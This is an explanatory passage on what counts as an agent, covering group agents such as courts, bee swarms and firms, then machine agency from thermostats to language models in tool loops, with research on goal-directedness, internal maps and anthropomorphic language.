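The simplest alternative treats talk of group attitudes as shorthand. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, cites Anthony Quinton for the view that ascribing a belief to a group summarises the beliefs of all or most of its members. "The union wants higher pay" would then mean that most members want higher pay. J. W. N. Watkins argued more generally that explanations of social events should refer to individuals and their situations. On this approach, if a group follows a charismatic leader, the leader's mind already explains what the group does, so there is no more need to attribute a mind to the group than to a puppet.

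Kirk Ludwig has worked out a more careful version. In Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, the main example is the sentence "We lifted the piano", which has two meanings:

- for each of us, there was a lifting of the piano that he or she alone brought about;
- there was one lifting of the piano, to which each of us, and nobody else, directly contributed.

Competitors at a strongman contest who say "We lifted it" could mean that each of them lifted it alone, while removal men normally mean that they lifted it together. Lifting it together is a single event with several agents, and Ludwig sees no need for a further agent called "the group". He extends this analysis in *From individual to plural agency* (2016), where he argues that collective action requires no group agents, and in *From plural to institutional agency* (2017), where he applies the same approach to companies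 and nation states.

The judges look like a counterexample. Johannes Himmelreich, to whom Ludwig's 2017 article replies, uses a version with three premises in which the court convicts a defendant whom no judge considers guilty. It is hard to see how that conviction could be the judges' own action.

Ludwig answers that "finds" has two meanings here. Each judge's private finding is an opinion about the evidence. The court's official finding results from a procedure that requires several people, so no judge could make it alone. All three judges contribute to the official finding by voting. They also intend it, because each intends beforehand that they will convict together if each premise gets a majority. A judge can rationally intend this while personally doubting that the defendant is guilty, just as a football referee can enforce an offside rule that he thinks is a bad one.

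Ludwig leaves open that an organisation could be an agent if it were organised in the right way. He denies only that sentences such as "the court convicted her" commit us to the existence of such an agent. Himmelreich also cites a thought experiment by Ned Block, in which the people of China exchange signals in the same pattern as the parts of a human mind and thereby control a body. Ludwig accepts, for the sake of argument, that this pattern would be enough for a mind. He says the whole system would then be one individual agent, and that statements about what it does would be no more about the Chinese people than statements about him are about his molecules.

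### A group mind or a rule for counting votes?

The paradox does refute the simplest shorthand view. Imagine a second company whose three workers all think that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but that the danger is slight. All three vote against the sacrifice, just as the workers in the first company did. Yet under premise-based voting, the first company gives up the pay rise and the second keeps it. So we can't work out a company's decision from its members' opinions about that decision alone.

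But a clerk who had all the ballot papers and knew the rule could work out the result in both companies. The decision depends only on the rule and the members' judgements taken together, as we would expect if the paradox were only about how to count votes. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule to three columns of answers, and few people would say that it had given the workers a common mind.

Roth identifies a related weakness in Pettit's argument. In his example, three colleagues travelling to a conference in Chicago have to decide whether to take the train from the airport. Each thinks the train fails a different one of three tests, so a majority thinks it passes each test. The group therefore decides to take the train, although none of them wants to. Roth asks why each of them would then get on.

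If each member intends to abide by the group's decisions, going along with one they disagree with makes sense from their own point of view. Their individual intentions then explain what the group does, without supposing that the group has a mind of its own. If members have no such intention, they go along against their own judgement, and an argument that appeals to what members have good reason to do can't rest on members who behave irrationally.

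Roth considers a second argument for accepting group minds, which is that the best explanation of social life requires them. This argument doesn't depend on the members being rational, but someone has to produce the explanation and show that it is better than the individualist ones. Roth observes that List and Pettit count firms as agents without citing a theory of the firm that depends on this assumption. They appeal instead to the fact that people resent, protest against or threaten firms.

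Some institutions seem to pass Dennett's test, on which treating something as an agent must improve our predictions. Suppose a court has ruled that emails can form a contract. Over twenty years, every judge on the court retires and is replaced by someone who privately disagrees with the ruling but follows precedent. A lawyer can predict the court's rulings correctly by assuming that the court regards such contracts as valid, but not by surveying the judges' private opinions. We could also explain the rulings judge by judge, as Dennett's Martians could describe a share purchase by the movements of the stockbroker's fingers. That explanation would be true, but we would have to redo it each time a judge retired.

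The case for group agents is therefore better for an institution that keeps a record and acts on it than for three people who vote once. The evidence for this is the stability of the court's rulings. Because of the doctrinal paradox, a group can also have reason to keep to such a record even against its members' current opinions. Ludwig can accept all of this and still say that only the judges act, because he is asking who performs the actions, not which description predicts them best.

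### A swarm without a constitution

Honeybees choose a new home collectively, without an organization chart, chairman or ballot. When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm gathers on a branch. *Choosing a home* (Seeley and Visscher, 2003) describes how several hundred scouts then fly out to look for cavities, and the dozen or so that find suitable ones report them with waggle dances on the surface of the swarm. Other scouts follow the directions, inspect the site and may dance for it too.

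Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose nest sites. They took swarms of about 7,500 bees to a nearly treeless island off Maine, where there were few natural nest sites, and offered each swarm five boxes. The best box held 40 litres. The other four held 15, which earlier trials had shown to be acceptable but less attractive. The swarms chose the best box in four out of five trials. Swarms choosing at random would do at least this well about 0.7% of the time.

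In the first trial the scouts found the best box last, nearly four hours after the first of the mediocre ones, and the swarm still chose it. Seeley and Buhrman attribute this to the scouts' dances, in which a scout returning from a better site makes more waggle runs and so advertises the site more strongly. In one of the preliminary trials, they enlarged the entrance of the bees' preferred box, which made it much less attractive. The number of scouts there fell at once, and within an hour the swarm took off towards the other box.

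Seeley and Visscher wanted to know how scouts sense that the swarm has decided. Before take-off, scouts make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. The scouts might start piping when all the dancers agree, or when enough scouts have gathered at one site. The researchers watched four swarms choose between two boxes, counting the bees at both boxes and recording the sounds of the swarm.

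Scouts consistently began piping after 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one of the boxes. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to begin. One swarm began piping when 15 to 20 bees were at one box, although the dances were still split almost evenly between the two boxes. Seeley and Visscher concluded that the scouts don't wait for a consensus and, more cautiously, that they may respond to a quorum. The researchers suggest that a quorum gives a better balance between speed and accuracy, as the choice of threshold does in the bent-coin example.

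The swarm also avoids both voting problems. A Condorcet cycle arises from comparing options in pairs, but scouts build up at all the sites at the same time, and the swarm prepares to leave when one site has enough of them. Each scout also combines volume and entrance size into the strength of her dance. The swarm counts only these overall opinions, which correspond to the judges' opinions about the conclusion, so it has no collective judgements about the premises that its choice could contradict.

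The scouts also have little reason to mislead one another, unlike the members of a board of directors, because they will all live in the same nest. Seeley and Buhrman treat the swarm as a unit that natural selection has shaped to choose well. It has much of the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an organism before calling it an agent. It plausibly meets List and Pettit's three conditions too, if we read the pattern of dances as its picture of the available sites. Ludwig's account of the judges doesn't apply to the swarm, since it would be far-fetched to say that each bee intends to follow a joint procedure. He holds that an imaginary hive mind, like Block's China, would be one individual agent if its organisation were enough for agency at all.

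### Crowds and markets

Most accounts don't count crowds and markets as agents, though both fit the minimal definition. John Searle describes people in a park who all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. The crowd fits the definition because it receives an observation and moves, but each person runs to keep dry and would do so even if alone. The shorthand view is correct here, since "the crowd wanted shelter" means only that the people in it did.

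French distinguished aggregates such as crowds from organisations partly by what happens when members leave. A crowd is just the people in it, whereas a company can replace all its staff and still owe the same debts. The difference may be one of degree, because a crowd that chooses a spokesman and agrees on demands has begun to turn into an organisation.

A market is a harder case because it can look intelligent. After a poor harvest, the price of wheat rises, which leads people to eat less of it and farmers to plant more. List and Pettit nevertheless don't count markets as agents, though they do count firms. The rise in price is a by-product of what many buyers and sellers do for their own purposes. The market itself adopts no forecast or target, and nobody needs to keep a set of judgements consistent on its behalf. If half the traders expect wheat prices to rise and half expect them to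 fall, the market isn't contradicting itself, and their disagreement is part of why they trade. The company that runs an exchange may be an agent, even though the market it hosts is not.

### Agents, legal persons and responsibility

Being a legal person is different from being an agent. A legal person can own property, make contracts and appear as a party in court. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held that a company was a separate person from its founder, who held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. Salomon's own thinking could account for all the company's decisions. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human representatives to speak for it, although the river doesn't deliberate. Conversely, a smuggling gang with a leader, a plan and a division of labour may be a group agent without being a legal person.

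Moral responsibility also requires more than agency. A dog or a toddler can act but isn't open to blame as an adult is. List, writing about group responsibility, separates the question of whether something is an agent from whether it is fit to be held responsible. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit gives three requirements for responsibility: the agent faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge what is at stake, and has enough control to act on that judgement. A honeybee swarm does not meet the second requirement. A company whose procedures let staff raise moral objections, and let the board act on them, could in principle meet all three.

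LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, distinguishes two meanings of "corporations are people". It can mean that people make up corporations, which is obvious, or that a corporation is itself a full member of the moral community, over and above its staff and owners, which is controversial.

Pettit's practical worry is that if only individuals can be held responsible, nobody may be responsible for some harms. Suppose the workers had instead agreed to buy the guard if at least one of three machines was dangerous, and each worker thought a different machine was the dangerous one. Every worker would then want the guard, but each machine would be voted safe by two to one, so under premise-based voting the company would refuse it. If somebody was then electrocuted, each worker could truthfully say that they had wanted the guard. Holding the company responsible as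 well would avoid this problem. An individualist can reply that the workers are responsible for adopting a procedure that could produce such a result, and for standing by it when it did. This reply is less convincing for an old institution, where the people who chose the procedure may have died long ago.

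## Which machines are agents?

A thermostat, a payroll program and a robot vacuum cleaner all turn observations into actions, so they are all agents in the minimal sense. Computer scientists have mostly wanted a finer distinction. Some classify machines by how they choose their actions, and others add conditions that most programs don't meet.

### Five designs for a heating controller

Russell and Norvig distinguish five types of agent program, and a heating controller can illustrate all of them. Suppose a house has cooled to 14°C overnight and its owner wants it at 20°C by 7 a.m.

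- A *simple reflex agent*, such as the ordinary thermostat, acts only on the latest observation.
- A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps track of things it can't currently observe. A controller whose only sensor is in the hall could estimate the temperature in the bedroom from how long the heating has been on.
- A *goal-based agent* works out which actions will achieve a stated goal. If the heating warms the house by 3° an hour, the controller calculates that it needs two hours and starts at 5 a.m. If the owner changes the deadline to 8, it starts at 6, and nobody has to rewrite its rules.
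- A *utility-based agent* gives each outcome a score, so it can weigh comfort against cost.
- A *learning agent* improves with experience. If new windows mean that the house warms by 4° an hour, the controller picks this up from its own readings and starts at 5.30.

A goal only separates success from failure, so Russell and Norvig add utility. Suppose two hours of heating cost £2 from 3 to 5 a.m. and £4 from 5 to 7, but a house heated early cools to 19° by 7. If the owner would pay £1 to avoid being a degree short, starting early costs £3 in total and is the better choice. If the owner would pay £3, the total is £5 and starting late is better.

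A programmer can add learning to any of the other four designs. A reflex agent could learn better rules, and a utility-based agent could learn how much its owner minds the cold.

These types describe programs, not policies. A reflex agent with a stored table of starting times could behave just like the goal-based controller until something changed that the table didn't cover.

### Agents and ordinary programs

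In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to explain how agents differ from other software. They point out that every program fits Russell and Norvig's definition if any input counts as sensing and any output counts as acting. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in ways that affect what it senses later.

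A payroll program reads the hours employees have worked and calculates their wages. Franklin and Graesser don't count it as an agent, because the wages don't normally affect what the program reads next time, and because after each run it does nothing until somebody starts it again. They exclude an ordinary spell checker for the same reasons, but think one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might well be an agent.

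Franklin and Graesser require an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but they accept goals that a designer has built in. A thermostat therefore qualifies, as does a bacterium. Their definition also makes agency depend on surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras isn't an agent in a dark room.

A firm could turn its payroll program into an agent in this sense without changing much of the code, by leaving the program running and having it check the company's bank balance before each payment. Each payment would then lower the next balance the program read. Whether a program is an agent therefore depends at least as much on how it is connected to the world as on what it calculates.

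In a 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak and a strong notion of agency. The weak notion has four conditions, which Franklin and Graesser quote:

- *autonomy*, which means working without direct human intervention and having some control over one's own actions and internal state;
- *social ability*, which means communicating with other agents or people;
- *reactivity*, which means responding to changes in good time;
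- *pro-activeness*, which means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

A thermostat is reactive, but it has no social ability and takes no initiative. The strong notion adds that designers think of the system, or build it, in terms people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. This extra condition doesn't require more impressive behaviour. Shoham's description of a light switch in terms of beliefs would meet it, although the switch fails the weak notion.

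The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes an AI agent as an automated entity that acts to achieve its goals, which is closer to Russell and Norvig's definition. "Automated" only means that the system works without human intervention under specified conditions. An AI agent need not be autonomous, which in the standard means able to change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control.

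### A language model alone and in a loop

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95. The text so far is the history, the tokens are the actions, and the model is a policy that gives each action a probability, so the minimal definition already applies.

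A simple program produces a whole reply by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. If we count only a single run of the model as the system, its output doesn't affect what it later receives. If we count the model and the program together, each token becomes part of the next input, but the system changes only its own text. When the reply ends, the system stops until somebody sends another message, just as the payroll program stops between runs.

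Developers can also put the model in a loop with tools. Suppose a user asks such a system to find out why a website's login page has stopped working. The model writes a command to run a test, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the error message to the text. The model then writes a change to a file and a command to rerun the test. Its outputs now change files, and the results come back as observations.

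The table below compares the two set-ups. The verdicts are mostly inferences from the definitions.

| Condition | Model alone | Model in a loop with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Receives observations and returns actions | yes | yes |
| Pursues an agenda over time and affects what it later senses | no | yes, while the task lasts |
| Autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness | communicates and responds, but takes no initiative | yes, with initiative mostly confined to the task |
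| Senses, responds and acts to achieve its goals | doubtful | yes, if the user's task counts as its goal |
| Has a goal, a generator of policies, a memory and an interface | no | yes, if it keeps a memory |
| Decides for itself when to start acting | no | usually not |

The condition about a generator of policies comes from *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, which contrasts agents, which pursue goals, with processes, the running programs that an operating system manages. A language model alone doesn't qualify as an agent because it has no lasting memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next.

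Some systems that run for months without supervision don't qualify either. A Kubernetes operator is a program that monitors a group of computers and applies known corrections when something departs from the desired state. Like a thermostat, it would pass Franklin and Graesser's test, but it fails this one because a developer fixed its policy in advance.

Programs that plan are harder to exclude. A spacecraft program called Remote Agent was making plans in flight a quarter of a century ago, but it worked from a description of possible states and actions that engineers had written beforehand. A language model in a loop often has no such description and has to work out as it goes what a tool does or whether a step is reversible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* treats this as a matter of degree, on a scale from fixed procedures to open-ended generation of policies. It also concedes that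 the model itself is a fixed function while in use.

The last row of the table reflects Dias Ferreira's complaint in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) that most current systems act only when something outside them, such as a request or a schedule, prompts them. A personal assistant that watched its user's messages all day would also have to judge whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent. He doesn't require an agent to be able to judge when to act, though. His minimum is perception, standing commitments, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraints, and feedback, and a system that acts only when prompted can meet it. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

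Looped systems now work through long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and companies have released newer models since.

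A long time horizon is evidence of competence, which isn't the same as agency. A payroll program also does in a minute what would take a clerk days, but somebody worked out its steps beforehand. A model in a loop has to find many of its own steps, which makes it natural to explain its behaviour by a goal. METR's August 2026 report on a July incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, explained the behaviour of a large group of software agents partly by what they were trying to find out.

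### Frozen weights and new effects

Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Of the heating controllers, the learning one adapts to new windows by itself, the goal-based one adapts if somebody types in the new heating rate, and the simple thermostat doesn't adapt.

A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay the same while people use it. The frozen Go network failed the test because its weights don't change either. But users can tell a language model that the rules have changed, which they can't do with the Go network.

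Suppose a model running in a loop manages a folder of documents. The user tells it that the "archive" command now destroys files and the "delete" command now archives them. From then on, the model uses "delete" for files it has to keep. Has its policy changed?

If a policy is a rule for every possible history, the system's policy hasn't changed, but by that definition a learning program's policy never changes either. The system's narrower policy for handling files has changed. The narrower definition fits the test better, because Kenton and colleagues give a system time to adjust to its new situation before they record its policy.

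Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same test. They call a system *functionally* an agent if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They distinguish several kinds of adaptation. A language model adapts to its context without changing its weights. Some robotic grippers adjust their own parameters when a finger stops responding properly, and humans can also rethink their whole strategy.

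A model with frozen weights can apparently pass the adaptation test, although this is an inference from Miehling and colleagues' classification, not an experimental result. They also doubt that language models represent outcomes well. They think the models rely on correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a self-driving car has a model of what steering and braking will do.

Being open to instruction can't be enough to make a machine an agent. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling, which people use to instruct the device that its action now has the opposite effect. The designers foresaw that one change and provided for it. The goal-based controller can cope with a wider range of changes, since it can adjust to any new heating rate, and a language model can respond to descriptions of changes that nobody foresaw. But the model's adaptation is temporary. If the next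 conversation doesn't include the message about the two commands, the model will go back to trying to archive files with a command that destroys them.

### Effort in a world of blocks

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as the share of a possible improvement over random behaviour that a model actually achieves:

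GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 readings would reduce that to 0.2 cm, so a careful builder would measure each block repeatedly.

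To estimate what a model could do, the researchers gave it the separate task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm and the model averaged 16.2 cm, the score would be

GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

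A model with poor eyesight, so to speak, can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measuring ability allows.

The other main tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version the model only states its answer. In another it has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt the task. A fourth task combines measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 runs of each task.

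Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, which is taller than any block could be. It then wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built its towers without taking them, and the towers weren't the best possible.

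Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. To test whether the length of the conversation explained the poor performance, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length wasn't the full explanation.

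Another possible explanation for the low scores is that developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early may be well directed towards a different goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The models they tested are also several generations old, and they left out the "thinking" models of the time because these often made up the environment's replies. Finally, the score doesn't help to decide what is an agent, because a very limited device that always performs as well as it can would score 1.

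### Keys, doors and maps

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. At each step the model received the whole grid as text and chose to move up, down, left or right. The main test used 300 grids, with ten attempts at each.

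About 97% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to familiar-looking layouts.

In one variation, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The comparison resembles Kenton and colleagues' procedure of cutting a causal link to see what a system still responds to. If the model had fetched the key purely as a means, it should almost never have picked it up once the door was gone, except when the key lay on its route. The rate still fell from 100% to 17%, so most of the behaviour did depend on the key's usefulness.

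Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that its training led it to associate keys with progress in games. It succeeded in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks designed to read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in a given square about 70% of the time. It located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The model therefore appears to hold an approximate map of the grid.

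A wrong turn by the model could be a sensible move on a mistaken map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. Some of these matches will be coincidence, because two of the four directions are often equally good.

Probes could also predict the model's next move, with 42% accuracy before the model had reasoned in writing and 66% after. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best probe got the next five moves exactly right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, guessing that the model would keep going straight would also beat random guessing.

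But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the start or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had found the map didn't affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They leave open whether the map causes the model's moves.

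### Does training make an agent?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin considers how a system learned as well as what it does now. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two ways of training a program. In *supervised learning*, the program learns from examples with correct answers, such as photographs labelled "cat". In *reinforcement learning*, the program's actions affect which situation it encounters next.

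Butlin argues that programs trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning both meet Dretske's conditions for agency, because both learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But he counts only those trained by reinforcement learning as agents. In a video game, going through a door may earn nothing but lead to a room full of treasure. Reinforcement learning can teach a program to choose the door because of what comes afterwards. Supervised learning, as Butlin describes it, only improves the response to each input separately.

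In a later article, Butlin (2023) adds a higher level. A program that uses a model of its environment to search ahead, as many game-playing programs do, can do what one could reasonably call acting for reasons.

Language models are hard to classify. Developers first train them to predict the next token of existing text, which is like supervised learning, since a wrong guess doesn't change the text that follows. They then usually add reinforcement learning. If each reply counts as one action and earns one score, there is no later situation for the action to affect. But if each token counts as an action, or if the training consists of long tasks with tools, the model learns to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to. On Butlin's view, then, of two models running in identical loops, one could be an agent and the other not, because their developers trained them differently.

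### Thresholds and degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung gives each system a profile with five dimensions, which he thinks is more informative than a yes or no: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. A chess program plans far ahead but can only move pieces on a board, while a thermostat warms the house without planning at all. A language model run in a loop can affect the world much more directly than the same model alone.

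One drawback of this approach is that it often can't rank two systems. The chess program and the thermostat each exceed the other on one dimension, and nothing in the profile determines which dimension matters more. That may accurately reflect the facts, but a law that applies only to agents would still need a cut-off.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold instead. In their model, an agent's accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment always influence both its actions and its goals, and those actions and goals influence the three factors in turn. A thermostat fails because nothing that happens to it changes its goal. A language model in a loop may set itself new subgoals as it learns more about a task, but whether that is enough depends on whether subgoals count as goals of its own.

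### Means and ends

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents. They apply three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues earlier used to separate bacteria from thermostats. A language model fails the individuality condition because its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own goals or standards. It partly fails the condition of being an active source of what it does, because it doesn't originate its interactions with users.

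They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It can carry out tasks that have a purposeful structure without having a purpose itself. But they also criticise people who dismiss language models as mere statistics. They argue that using these models changes human agency more deeply than earlier tools did. For instance, when a writer accepts the model's ending for a half-formed sentence, the software has helped form the intention as well as carry it out.

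The claim about individuality is somewhat harder to defend for a model in a loop. The model can write notes that it reads the next day, or edit the program that runs it, so its activity affects it later. But it still doesn't make or repair its network or the computers it runs on, the way a bacterium makes and repairs its membrane. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charging dock is arguably closer to self-maintenance, but it too relies on a factory for every part.

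Much of the disagreement with Miehling and colleagues disappears once we separate choosing the means from choosing the end. Their functional agency requires a system to find its own way to an objective, but explicitly doesn't require it to choose that objective. Barandiaran and Almendros require goals that arise from the system itself. If a model repairs a login page only because a user asked, but works out how to do it unaided, it can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

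## Is it anthropomorphic to call a computer system an agent?

Suppose an engineer reports that "the agent decided to delete the old backups because it wanted to free up space". Readers learned the words "decided" and "wanted" from people, who usually understand what they are doing, care how it turns out and can take the blame for it. The objection to calling software an agent is that readers will expect the same of the software. The argument runs as follows:

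1. People learn words such as "agent", "decides" and "wants" by applying them to one another, and associate them with understanding, feeling and responsibility.
2. When they read these words about software, they tend to believe that the software has those qualities too.
3. The minimal definition of an agent gives no support to this belief, since even a thermostat meets it.
4. Calling software an agent therefore encourages beliefs that nobody has given people a reason to hold.

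Anthropomorphism means ascribing human mental qualities to something without sufficient grounds. A researcher who uses "agent" in the minimal sense isn't doing this, because the definition includes no mental qualities. The objection is about how readers will interpret the word, so it depends heavily on step 2, a psychological claim that experiments can test.

### The case against mental words

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an early version of the objection against his own colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he criticised "wishful mnemonics", names for pieces of code that describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what they needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and trying to convince people that G0034 understands something. He thought that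 the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The minimal definition passes McDermott's test. If we replace "agent" with "G0034" everywhere, G0034 receives observations and returns actions, and every theorem about policies still holds. So the mathematics doesn't rely on the word's human associations. But McDermott could then fairly ask why mathematicians chose a word with those associations when they could manage without it.

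Edsger Dijkstra, who helped found programming as an academic discipline, wrote in 1975 that using anthropomorphic terminology for computing systems was a symptom of professional immaturity. He gave a reason in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988). People act in time, so a programmer who pictures a program as a person will follow what it does step by step. Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove things about all of a program's possible runs at once. This objection has little to do with attributing feelings to computers.

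A well-known puzzle shows the difference. If we cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners are the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Imagining somebody laying the dominoes one by one doesn't help us see this, because there are far too many ways to try.

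Dijkstra's complaint applies more to how engineers talk than to the formal definition of an agent. A policy covers all possible histories, and proofs about policies don't usually follow one agent through one history.

The philosopher John Searle argued that mental words are literally false of machines such as thermostats. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasts a thirsty person with a "thirsty" lawn. The person has a real desire for water, an example of what Searle calls *intrinsic* intentionality. We only speak of the lawn *as if* it wanted water, because it is dry and would grow better with it. Searle insists that as-if intentionality isn't a kind of intentionality. If it were, he says, everything would have a mind, since water flowing downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

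The minimal definition requires neither kind of intentionality, so it is compatible with Searle's distinction. But the distinction does count against inferring that a machine wants to win because it behaves as if it wanted to. Dennett would reply that wanting is nothing more than a pattern that makes behaviour predictable.

### Language models and official definitions

Language models make the problem harder because they produce the kind of evidence people normally use to recognise a mind. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, compares two prompts in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model may continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle, twinkle, little" with "star". In both cases it calculates which words are likely to come next, so Shanahan thinks it is misleading to say the model *knows* who walked on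 the Moon. He doesn't object to everyday shorthand, since nobody is misled by the remark that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues give an example in which describing a chatbot in human terms leads to a false prediction. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions, and eventually gives up and asks for the answer. A person would have had one object in mind from the start. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to say that the chatbot is playing the part of somebody who has thought of an object. This description fits the behaviour better, although a system that privately wrote down its object at the start could stick to it.

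Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this reaction to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They also blame grammar, because the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker. They would prefer researchers to report observing certain outputs, but they accept mental words as shorthand if the writer makes clear how much the words mean.

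*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven definitions of AI agents from governments, international bodies and industry, and finds that many describe agents in terms of human thought. For example, the government of New South Wales says agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego call this "definitional anthropomorphism" and argue that it leads regulators to focus on the machine's supposed judgement instead of engineering decisions, such as which databases a program may use.

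The words "learn" and "remember", for example, could cause practical trouble. A deployed model's weights are normally fixed, so Osmond and Jego attribute its apparent learning to text that the surrounding program stores and adds to later prompts. A regulator who thought "learns" meant that the model itself was changing might keep retesting the model and never inspect the stored text.

Anthropomorphic language is hard to avoid even for Osmond and Jego, who propose defining an agentic AI system as one that "pursues defined goals by autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". They took these terms from developers' documentation and presumably mean them in a technical sense, but the officials in New South Wales could say the same about their own wording.

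### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy chose an example that sounds absurd. He ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. By his own distinction, this ascription was legitimate but of little use.

These beliefs can be false. A thermostat with a candle under it in a cold room "believes" that the room is too hot and keeps the heating off. Describing it this way correctly predicts what it does without implying that it feels the heat.

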